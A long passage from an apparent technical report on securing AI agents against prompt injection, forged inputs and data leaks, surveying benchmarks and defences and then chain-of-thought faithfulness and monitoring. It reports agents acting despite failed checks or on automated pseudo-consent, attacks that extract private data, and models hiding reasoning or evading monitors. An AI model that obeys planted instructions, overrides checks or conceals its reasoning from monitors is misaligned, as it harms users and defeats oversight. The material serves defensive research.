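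The threshold rule can still pick the better action on average if the company knows how common forgeries are. With 1,000 genuine notices a year and five forged ones, a notice is genuine with probability 0.995, so the agent could act on it with a threshold of 0.98. But if attackers discover that forgeries work and send 50, the probability drops to about 0.95, below the threshold, and acting on a notice is no longer the better choice. Forgeries can become more common because the agent trusts the notices, which does not happen with faulty searches.

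The argument covers only forgeries that match an honest text exactly. Many real forgeries contain mistakes that a filter or the model itself may catch, so checking for them is still useful. But a one-line change of address is easy to forge perfectly because the honest version contains so little. A signature that the harness checks would help, because the result of the check differs between the honest and forged cases, but adding "this sender has been verified" to the text would not, because the forger can write that too.

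### Getting beyond the text

A second source can distinguish the two situations if the attacker does not control it. For example, the company might have Keller's address in a contract. Suppose each source is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about once in 10,000 cases, but if the second source copies the first, both are wrong once in 100.

The agent also has to act on what the second source shows. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated run in which an agent handles a building permit. A summary listed all inspections as passed, but the agent looked up the source records, which showed that the fire-safety inspection was still awaiting a repeat visit. A simulated user pressed the agent to keep things moving, and it closed the permit anyway.

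A check outside the model would have blocked that last step. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a check in ARGUS, a system for agents whose tools fail. The operator sets the conditions for each sensitive operation in advance. For example, ARGUS requires a successful scan of the file and a valid authorisation before an upload. If the scanner crashes, the authorisation still counts, but the file still needs a successful scan. The agent may use another scanner, but it cannot avoid the scan by choosing a different upload tool. ARGUS ties the scan result to the file's exact contents and destination, so a later edit makes the result invalid. It also checks again just before the upload, because the file or the permission may have changed.

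The order of steps matters too. A rule may require a backup of the original file before any change, and an agent that edits the file before backing it up has performed both operations but lost the original. ARGUS therefore tests a recovery plan on copies of the files and rejects the plan if a condition fails at any step. Ma and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only if every sensitive operation passes through the check and nothing can change between the check and the operation.

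Sometimes the agent doesn't need to find out which situation it is in, because one action is acceptable in both.

| Action | If Keller has changed addresses | If the notice is forged |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the new address | The email arrives | A stranger reads Keller's data |
| Write to the old address | The email may go unread | The email arrives |
| Have an employee phone Keller on the number already on file | A short delay | A short delay, and Keller learns of the attempt |

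The phone call is never the fastest option, but its worst result is a delay. It also gives the agent the second source it lacked.

### What caution costs

The attacker in Ma and colleagues' study never writes instructions to the agent and only makes protective services fail. For example, the attacker can exhaust a file scanner's usage quota by running another application that shares it. An agent that continues anyway uploads an unscanned file. Stopping is safe, but it still lets the attacker put the agent out of service.

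This is denial of service through caution. In the email case, where a stop counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong email as a loss of 99, an attacker who forces a hundred stops does more damage than one who causes a single wrong email. A filter that halts the agent whenever it detects a suspicious phrase has the same weakness, because anyone who can write into the agent's context can trigger it. The company can reduce the damage by giving the scanner its own quota, keeping a second scanner, and halting only the task that contained the phrase. Ma and colleagues sensibly aim for an agent that can finish if an equally protected route exists and stops if none does.

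Stopping halfway through a task may be worse than either finishing or never starting. Suppose the agent replaces Keller's order by cancelling the old one and then placing the new one. Stopping before the cancellation causes a loss of perhaps 1, but stopping afterwards leaves Keller with no order and might cause a loss of 40. The cancellation therefore lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 0.59. Doubts that should have kept the agent from starting may no longer justify stopping, so the agent should check everything it can before it cancels. An attacker can exploit the drop by sending false information only after the cancellation.

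Asking a person for approval causes delay and also leads to the confirmation fatigue that Kolluri and colleagues describe. This fatigue arises because approving requests unread is usually right. If an employee gets 200 requests a day and one of them is bad, approving them all unread is right 99.5 per cent of the time, and the employee receives almost no feedback that would correct the habit.

### Responses between acting and stopping

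Most situations leave room for something between carrying on and stopping. Each of the usual responses makes sense only under certain conditions.

| Response | When it is suitable | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | A person knows or can find out what the agent cannot, and can answer in time | "Has Keller changed addresses?" |
| Continue read-only | The missing fact is somewhere the agent may look, and looking reveals nothing | Search the contracts for an address |
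| Take reversible actions only | The harness knows how to undo each action, and nobody will rely on the result first | Save a draft |
| Hand over | The task cannot wait, and a person has the authority and information to finish it | An employee writes to Keller herself |
| Stop | No permitted action is good enough, and the current state can last until someone looks | Leave the email unsent and report it |

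The threshold rule also applies to asking the employee. Suppose asking loses 0.5 through delay and the attention it takes, and she always knows the answer. With a 90 per cent chance that the email is right and a loss of 1 for stopping, asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average. Stopping is worth −1 and acting −9, so asking is best. But if she approves everything unread, asking is worth −9.5, which is worse than acting without asking. For asking to be better than stopping in this example, she has to catch about 87 per cent of the wrong emails. A company could measure her catch rate by occasionally inserting harmless test requests that she ought to refuse.

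In read-only mode, the harness should limit the agent to sources inside the company, or to queries whose contents are already public. A call that fetches data can also send data out, as the tracking query does with the order number.

Handing over passes the problem to a person who may be less able to solve it. Kröger and Brettin consider errors rather likely when a remote operator has to deal with a stopped car. After a long stretch with little to do, the operator must suddenly grasp what has happened, possibly from incomplete data and while supervising other vehicles. German and Swiss rules make the task a little easier by having the car propose one or more manoeuvres for the operator to accept or choose from. Similarly, an agent could tell the employee which steps it has completed and which fact it could not establish, and propose two or three possible next steps.

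As with other safeguards, the harness, not the model, should choose how to respond to untrusted context, because an attacker who can forge a change of address can also forge a reason to restore full permissions.

### Undoing completed steps

A database can undo a failed task as if it had never begun, because it holds back all the changes until every one has succeeded. An agent that works across a warehouse, a bank and a mail server usually cannot do this, because each system commits its own step immediately. The agent can instead pair each step with a compensating action that reverses its effect as far as possible. If a later step fails, the harness runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

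| Step in replacing Keller's order | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the new goods | Release them | Another client may have found them sold out |
| 2. Charge the difference in price | Refund it | Two entries on Keller's statement |
| 3. Cancel the old order | Reinstate it | The goods may have gone to someone else |
| 4. Email Keller | Send a correction | Keller has read the first email |

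The last column shows why the order of steps matters. This version reserves the new goods before it cancels the old order, so if the first step fails, Keller still has her old order. The email comes last because a correction cannot undo what she has already read. If the harness keeps an exact copy of a file from before the change, as ARGUS requires, the company can restore the original, which is better than compensating for the change.

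A compensating action can itself fail, and the harness may be unable to tell whether the original step took place. If the payment service times out, the charge may have gone through before the connection broke. If it didn't, a refund would return money that was never collected. The usual solution is to give each request an identifier and have the service carry out requests with the same identifier only once. The harness can then safely repeat the charge or the refund until it gets a response. It should also save a record of each step before starting it, because a crash could otherwise leave no trace that the step had begun.

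Undoing an action needs the same safeguards as taking it. If a message reading "payment failed, please reverse the order" is enough to trigger the undo sequence, anyone who can forge it can cancel a client's order. The harness should therefore confirm the failure with the payment service itself.

When a step of an approved plan fails, ARGUS stops the remaining steps and reports that it has carried out only part of the plan. An employee who reads a report such as "new goods reserved, old order cancelled, refund failed twice, no email sent" can fix the problem, but one who reads only "task failed" may place the order again.

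## Experiments on data tracking and prompt injection

A proof can show that a label check works when the labels are right, but not how often a given model obeys a planted instruction or how many ordinary tasks the check prevents. Researchers measure both in a simulated workplace, where they give an agent ordinary tasks and plant instructions in text it will read.

### A simulated workplace

The FIDES team tested its label checks on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated environments. These contain invented emails, bank accounts, bookings and messages, and about 70 tools that read or change them. The benchmark has 97 tasks that a user might set and 27 goals that an attacker might have, and it pairs every task with every goal in the same environment.

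| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one pair, the user wants a count of the day's appointments and the attacker wants the agent to send a security code to an outside address. The benchmark places the attacker's text where a third party could realistically write and the agent has to look to complete its task, such as the body of an email. The results therefore show what agents do after reading planted text, not how often they encounter it.

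After each run, a short program inspects the environment to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because a text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. They report three scores:

- Task success without attacks is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent completes.
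- Task success under attack is the share of the 629 pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success is the share of the 629 pairs in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate has to be read alongside the other scores. A low rate can also result from a weak agent or a poorly designed attack. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute this to weaker models following the planted text but then failing at the attacker's task. An attack that addressed the user by the wrong name succeeded in 23.2 per cent of cases, compared with 45.8 per cent for one that used no name.

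The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so scores from different versions are not strictly comparable.

### What FIDES and CaMeL scored

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when its checks were on. Costa and colleagues found that attacks got through every agent design they tested without the checks, including FIDES, so hiding untrusted text from the planner was not enough by itself. The perfect score depends on well-chosen labels, which Costa and colleagues took from the benchmark's own attacks.

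Under the same checks, FIDES completed more tasks than a basic agent: 8 per cent more with GPT-4o and 16 per cent more with o1, a reasoning model. With the checks off for both, FIDES completed 6.3 per cent fewer tasks than the basic agent because hiding and revealing text takes extra steps.

Li and colleagues later ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with newer models to compare it with their own system, PACE. The attack figures below are for whichever group of attacks worked best against each combination of model and defence.

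| Model | Measure | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | Attack success | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| | Tasks completed | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Attack success | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
| | Tasks completed | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Attack success | 100.0% | 36.1% | 8.1% |
| | Tasks completed | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

CaMeL greatly reduced attack success, but it also lowered the task completion rate by 16 to 27 percentage points. An attack success rate of 36 per cent is surprisingly high for a design that checks labels before sensitive calls. Part of the reason may be CaMeL's policies, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as Python functions that allow or deny a call. Such a function blocks only what its writer thought to forbid, so the attack success rate depends on the policies used in the test as well as on CaMeL itself.

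More strangely, Li and colleagues found that attacks on WASP, a benchmark of website tasks, succeeded more often with FIDES (24 to 40 per cent of cases) than with no defence (5 to 19 per cent). Label checks should not help an attacker, so the problem may lie in how the researchers adapted FIDES to websites. These results need independent confirmation, partly because researchers who propose a new defence have less reason to tune older ones.

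On a further benchmark, AgentDyn, CaMeL let no attacks through with two of the three models, but it completed no tasks with them either.

Li and colleagues also tested the parts of PACE separately, using the Qwen model. On the AgentDojo cases, cutting the paths from secret or untrusted data stopped every attack but lowered the share of tasks completed from 76.8 to 13.6 per cent. Checking each call against what the user had asked for also stopped every attack, and the agent still completed 64.6 per cent of tasks.

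### Following data that the model has reworded

Tools that follow copied data lose track when a model rewords text, acts on it without repeating it, or saves it for another session. Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to recover all three kinds of flow from finished logs.

For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint collects the sources that could have influenced the call, including notes from earlier sessions, whose labels it stores with the notes. It then looks for evidence in order of cost:

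1. It searches the call for a unique code that it added to the source when the agent read it.
2. It looks for wording that the source and the call share.
3. It compares their meaning, using lists of numbers that represent each text.
4. It repeats that comparison passage by passage, because one planted sentence barely affects the overall meaning of a long page.
5. If it has found nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call with a neutral text in place of the source.

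The last step prompts for a prediction of what the agent would do, which is weaker evidence than rerunning the agent.

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, data from an untrusted or confidential source is meant to reach or influence a sensitive call, and in the other 200 it is not. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model and used the majority result. The table shows how many of the 200 flows each tool found, grouped by the evidence needed.

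| Evidence needed | Flows | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted code | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Similar meaning in one passage | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Influence on the decision only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Total | 200 | 187 | 108 |

On the 200 scenarios without a flow, NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms and FIDES raised 106. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flows found with the share of alarms that were right, were 0.928 and 0.522. FIDES flagged 54 per cent of the scenarios with a flow and 53 per cent of those without, so it did no better than chance. It never raised an alarm in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests that Cai and colleagues had not connected it properly there. Excluding those four raises both rates to about two thirds, which is still no better than chance.

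That result is fair for what TaintBench tests, but FIDES determines whether a path is permitted, not whether the model used what it read. The two tools scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, older benchmarks that count unsafe actions instead of data flows.

In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, the semantic evidence had become too weak, mostly after repeated rewording. In the other three, the source had only influenced the agent's decision. Most false alarms came from texts on the same topic or from facts the model already knew. In the email case, a legitimate sentence about discounts could resemble the note about Brandt closely enough to trigger a false alarm.

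NeuroTaint may well make more errors in practice. It normally reports a match at a similarity of 0.60, but Cai and colleagues list a stricter threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If those policies apply to the scenarios without a flow, the tool's settings included a hint about the right answer, and its false-alarm rate would have been higher without it.

Also, far fewer than half of a company's runs are likely to contain a flow. If one run in 100 contained one, NeuroTaint would find about 94 of the 100 flows in 10,000 runs and raise about 790 false alarms. Only about one alarm in nine would be real. A second model can review the alarms. In TaintBench, Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real ones. The audit itself needs little computation, averaging 0.25 seconds per run and 457 tokens for each question about influence.

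When the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 54.7 per cent of the flows. Stronger models sometimes refuse before they reach the sensitive call. TaintBench's labels describe the scenario, not what happened in the run, so a flow that the agent prevented can count as a miss.

NeuroTaint's good results come from its own authors' benchmark. In their survey of tracing research, Wang and colleagues mark the NeuroTaint and FIDES papers as not yet peer reviewed. They found no benchmark that tests a complete chain of provenance.

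### Leaks without a planted instruction

An outsider can also obtain private data by asking for it in the right way. Shim and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 105 scenarios in simulated office applications, running each three times. In each scenario, the agent holds someone's private data, and another person tries to get it over several turns of conversation. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and DeepSeek-R1 judged which private items had leaked.

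The main comparison is between FlowSeal, which relies on a separate checking model, and a prompt that tells the agent to check who is asking and to obtain the owner's consent. Earlier researchers developed the prompt by repeatedly attacking and improving a simpler version.

| How the attacker asks | Items leaked with the consent prompt | Items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Claims urgency or consent (earlier attack) | 3.0% | 0.3% |
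| Presents the request as shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Asks the agent to correct a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splits the request between two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

(The paper's text gives 38.5 per cent, not 43.8, for the consent prompt in the last row.)

The improved consent prompt did worse than the simpler version against all three new attacks. Under the shared-work attack, for instance, leaks rose from 31.8 to 52.2 per cent. The improvements helped only against the kinds of attack that the earlier researchers had used to develop them.

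The agent with FlowSeal completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks that required no private data, compared with 44.7 per cent for the improved prompt and 75.9 per cent for the simpler one. When the owner was willing to consent to a legitimate request, it passed on the data in only 32.7 per cent of cases, while the agents with the other defences did so in 61 to 86 per cent. It also asked for consent less often. This is a serious drawback for a company whose clients regularly need their own records, and the score on harmless tasks does not reflect it.

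Shim and colleagues also tested FlowSeal with the separate model unavailable. When FlowSeal failed closed, blocking all messages to unknown recipients, 1.3 per cent of items leaked under the shared-work attack, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When it failed open, the agent completed 79.4 per cent of those tasks but leaked 24.9 per cent of items.

In normal operation, FlowSeal raised the cost of a run from $0.092 to $0.109 and increased the delay by 37 per cent, largely because the agent rewrites and resends blocked messages.

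In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list attack leaked 34.7 per cent of items past a different prompt-based defence and none past FlowSeal. However, this test counted a leak only if a private fact appeared word for word in what the agent wrote, so it would have missed paraphrases. The study also excludes prompt injection and does not compare FlowSeal with FIDES, so its leak rates cannot be compared with the AgentDojo scores.

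### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark with fixed attacks gives defenders an advantage they don't have against real attackers, because they can tune a defence until it passes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed how large this advantage is. They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to make a model break its rules). Their attacks repeatedly tried a text against the defended model, scored the result and revised the text.

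Most of the 12 defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but later attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. For two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from as little as 1 per cent with fixed attacks to over 95 per cent. For a model trained to ignore planted instructions, it rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The best of four filters that scan for suspicious text let through 71 per cent of attacks.

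In a competition with more than 500 participants, the human attackers together succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that researchers can only try hard to break it and fail. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in some tests, details of the defence, so their rates apply to a determined attacker. The researchers accept that filters can still stop less sophisticated ones.

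None of the 12 defences tracks information flow, so the study does not show that label checks fail in the same way. To get past label checks, an attacker has to find a missing label, a harmful call that the checks allow, or a way to mislead whatever model decides on exceptions.

Li and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They chose 30 AgentDojo pairs in which the attacker's goal went beyond what the user had authorised, and allowed an automated search up to 50 runs for each. The search succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11.4 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). The test also favoured PACE, because its permission check is designed to block unauthorised actions. An attacker who only wanted to put a false delivery date in an authorised email would have been a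 harder test.

Shim and colleagues designed their new attacks against consent prompts, not FlowSeal, so FlowSeal has not yet been tested against an attacker who has studied it. They mention one untested attack, which extracts a fact in pieces that each look harmless.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests agents that operate websites, and lets the attacker query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the attack separately for each defence. The feedback sometimes includes the defence's explanation of its decision, which is a good reason to keep refusal messages short where outsiders can read them. FlowSeal's separate model, for example, returns only one word.

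### Injection rates for recent models

Model developers also report how well their models resist prompt injection. Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had one sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. That is an improvement if the tests were comparable, but the ratio does not show the remaining risk, since the failure rate could have fallen from 60 to 10 per cent or from 0.6 to 0.1 per cent. A buyer would need to know the failure rate, the number of attempts allowed, and whether safeguards outside the model were on.

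Even a complete figure would apply only to the tasks and attacks tested, so a vendor could truthfully quote very different figures for the same model. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna with no added defence, the most successful attacks worked in 100 per cent of cases on AgentDojo, 19.5 per cent on AgentDyn and 4.8 per cent on WASP.

### From a test score to a live system

Benchmarks are most useful for comparisons. If two agents face the same tasks and attacks, a large difference in their scores probably reflects a difference in protection, at least for tasks of that kind. A company can use such a comparison to choose between two designs or to check that an update has not made its agent worse.

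A score of zero is much harder to carry over to a live system. AgentDojo's attacks, like the 48 in the test of Aegis, are not a random sample of real attacks, and the company's tools, labels and policies differ from the benchmark's. The attack score also measures only whether the attacker's goal in that pair was achieved, so it would not change if the agent put a client's name into a web search along the way.

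In a live system, nobody has a list of the true data flows, so nobody can count how many the tracking misses. The company could create a false client record with a unique name and search its outgoing mail and queries for that name. Finding it would prove a leak, but a search that found nothing would show only that this record had not left under that name by a route the company was watching.

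## Experiments on why an agent acted

If the name of a planted client record turns up in an outgoing email, the company knows there was a leak but not why the agent wrote the name there. An investigator who asks why may want to know which rule or approval allowed the action, what reason the model wrote down, or which input caused the action. She might get these answers about the email to Keller.

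| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What allowed it? | The employee approved the draft | An approval record tied to the exact text |
| What reason did the model write? | "Keller is a long-standing client, so I will mention her discount" | The saved chain of thought |
| What caused it? | The note about Brandt's discount | Repeated runs with and without the note |

The answers give different sources for the discount, but each correctly answers its own question. The approval shows that the employee overlooked the mistake. An investigator who relied on the written reason would look for a loyalty discount that Keller never had. Only the repeated runs show that the discount came from the note, which could cause the same mistake again.

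A model's reasoning can also contradict an apparent approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its chain of thought had identified the messages as automated. A log containing only the request and the reply could have looked like a record of consent.

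### The hint experiment

To test whether a chain of thought gives the real reason for an answer, researchers need a case in which they know the reason. They create one by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then call the chain of thought faithful if it acknowledges the hint.

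Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and always hinting at a wrong answer. Five kinds of written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young then used two methods to classify the reasoning.

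| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
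| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods differ most on the professor hint. The keyword search accepted any matching mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the email case, "there is a note about a discount" would only mention the note, while "I am adding the discount because of the note" would explain the action. Even a mention would give the investigator something to test.

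As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its 2025 result. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge may have been more generous, and the model may have changed. A faithfulness rate measured with one kind of hint therefore cannot be applied to another, let alone to an agent's tool calls. Young also ran each question only once without a hint and once with each hint. Because identical requests can produce different answers, some of the changed answers may have been due to chance, and Young would have counted those as unacknowledged influence.

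A company that saves only the finished email may lose the sentence that mentioned the note. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the final answer almost never mentions an influence that the reasoning omits.

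### What a reader can learn from the reasoning

A chain of thought can be useful evidence even when it leaves things out. Researchers call it monitorable if a reader can tell from it what the model did or was trying to do. On a difficult task, a model may need to write down intermediate steps to reach the answer, and those steps can reveal a plan that the final output does not.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to produce the same output. The Google DeepMind team found high monitorability in several frontier models on difficult benchmarks. However, a good rationalisation can pass both tests. "Keller is a long-standing client, so I will mention her discount"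 is easy to follow and is enough to produce the sentence in the email, but it doesn't mention the note.

OpenAI uses tests that can expose such an omission. In some, testers change an input and a second model, called the monitor, judges whether the change influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of tests that also covers other kinds of behaviour.

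| What the monitor can read, besides the inputs | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer texts |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, including more that are empty or nearly empty. In a health test called "Patient opinion", the problem persisted in longer chains of thought. The inserted change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often than Sol's, so an investigator would want both the reasoning and the answer.

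Astra can also change its reasoning text on request far more reliably than earlier models. OpenAI gave the models instructions such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

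The text can still be useful despite this ability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that how control related to monitorability depended on the kind of control and the kind of test. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to hide misconduct, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings on evasion come largely from tests with such instructions. The result in "Patient opinion" is more relevant to ordinary records because nobody told the model to hide the influence.

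### What training can do to the text

During reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader penalises suspicious reasoning in the chain of thought, the model can improve its score by behaving better or by no longer writing that reasoning down. Someone who later reads the chain of thought would have trouble telling which the model had learned.

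Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that it had accidentally let graders read the chains of thought of some recent models during training. Anthropic made a similar mistake, which affected 8 per cent of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning did not measurably affect its graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability stayed about the same during the affected training.

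Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, considers this moderately strong evidence that the damage was small, but explains how both tests could miss a rare change. The affected grader handled 1.5 per cent of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those, and the grader penalised only them, the penalty would affect 15 in every million of the model's attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might then learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability stayed the same. Redwood Research thinks such suppression is unlikely and puts the probability at perhaps 3 per cent.

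Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep that reasoning informative. Redwood Research notes that a model can inherit uninformative reasoning if its developer trains it on an earlier model's text, and that rewards for final outputs can also change the chain of thought. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of its reasoning, yet Astra's control over its reasoning increased over the course of reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

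A company that buys access to a model can't check any of this from one saved run. It can use the reasoning to decide which inputs to test first, but it should not rule out an input just because the reasoning never mentions it.

### Removing one input and running again

A counterfactual test measures how an action's frequency changes when the tester alters only one input. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines an outcome as caused by a change if it occurs with the change but would not have occurred without it. Nobody can observe both versions of the same run, so the tester compares rates over many runs.

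The investigator restores the context from just before the model wrote the email and replaces the mail tool with a dummy. She then has the model write the email 200 times from each of four versions of the context. The results below are invented.

| Context | Emails mentioning a discount |
|---|---|
| As saved | 84 of 200 (42%) |
| Without the note about Brandt | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| With a note about Brandt's opening hours instead | 8 of 200 (4%) |
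| Without the tracking reply | 82 of 200 (41%) |

Removing the note lowers the rate by 39 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 32 to 46. In the third row, a harmless note about Brandt does not have the same effect, so the discount itself seems to matter. Removing the tracking reply changes the rate by one point, which could easily be chance.

These rates also help explain the email that Keller received. Out of 100 runs, about 42 mention a discount with the note and 3 without it. Even if all 3 would have been among the 42, the other 39 needed the note. The note therefore caused at least 39/42, or 93 per cent, of the discount mentions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of minimum share to score monitors, so that a monitor is not penalised for failing to blame an input for outcomes that would have happened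 anyway.

The conclusion is much weaker if other inputs often produce the same result. If 30 per cent of the emails mention a discount without the note, the minimum share falls to 12/42, or 29 per cent. The true share could still be 100 per cent, because the runs that mention a discount without the note might not have mentioned it with the note. More runs would make both rates more precise but would not close the gap between 29 and 100 per cent.

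Two inputs can also hide each other's effect. Suppose the price list shows Brandt's discount too, and either document is enough to mislead the model. Removing the note leaves the rate at 40 per cent, removing the price list leaves it at 41, and removing both lowers it to 3. An investigator who removed one document at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had an effect. Testing every combination of ten documents would take 1,024 versions of the context.

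She also has to choose where to restart the run. If she removes the note only at the last step, she misses any effect it had earlier, such as leading the agent to open the price list. If she restarts earlier, the agent may make a call that wasn't in the original run. The record has no reply to that call, so she has to simulate one, and the result depends partly on her simulation. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model since the original run.

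Experiments on rare actions need many more runs. If an agent leaks data once in 1,000 runs, there is about an 82 per cent chance that 200 runs will show no leak. Published tests avoid this problem by concentrating on inputs with a visible effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) includes only cases in which the change alters at least 5 per cent of outputs, and OpenAI does not report such tests if fewer than 10 per cent of cases show a detectable effect. Their scores therefore provide little evidence about an input that causes one bad email in a hundred.

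### Finding the step that went wrong

A failure may become visible long after the mistake that caused it. In the email case, the complaint is about the sending step, but the mistake may have happened when the agent saved an ambiguous note, when the harness loaded it, or when the model misread it. Someone able to correct one step and rerun everything after it could test each possibility. Most automated methods instead have a model read the log and name the faulty step.

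Early results were poor. Who&When is a benchmark of logs from failed runs by groups of agents. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of the first three methods tested on it identified the responsible step in only 14.2 per cent of cases. Models that can read very long texts also performed poorly at locating the errors in TRAIL, a collection of traces in which people have marked the errors.

Those scores are a baseline from early methods and do not show the limit of what current models can do. In 2026, Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records reached 98.3 per cent in the scripted test described earlier, but that test used faults the records were meant to reveal, so the result cannot be compared with the Who&When score.

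In experiments that Shah and Kathrotia cite, deliberately inserted errors spread further as chains of agents grew longer, and blind retries repeated them. A log of such a run can contain dozens of wrong steps, even though only the first needs correcting.

### Following a claim back to its evidence

A reviewer may only need to check whether the agent's final claim is justified, not find a fault. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that lets the reviewer start from the claim and work backwards. The tool collects Codex's records without modifying the agent.

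LEDGER first uses ordinary software to copy the session's transcript unchanged and sort its contents into messages, tool calls, results and other records. A language model then groups related records into single pieces of work, such as a command with its output, and groups those into phases such as inspection or validation. It also adds links showing, for example, that a step *uses* a file, a test *checked* a change, or a result *supports* a claim. The reviewer can open the original record behind any of them.

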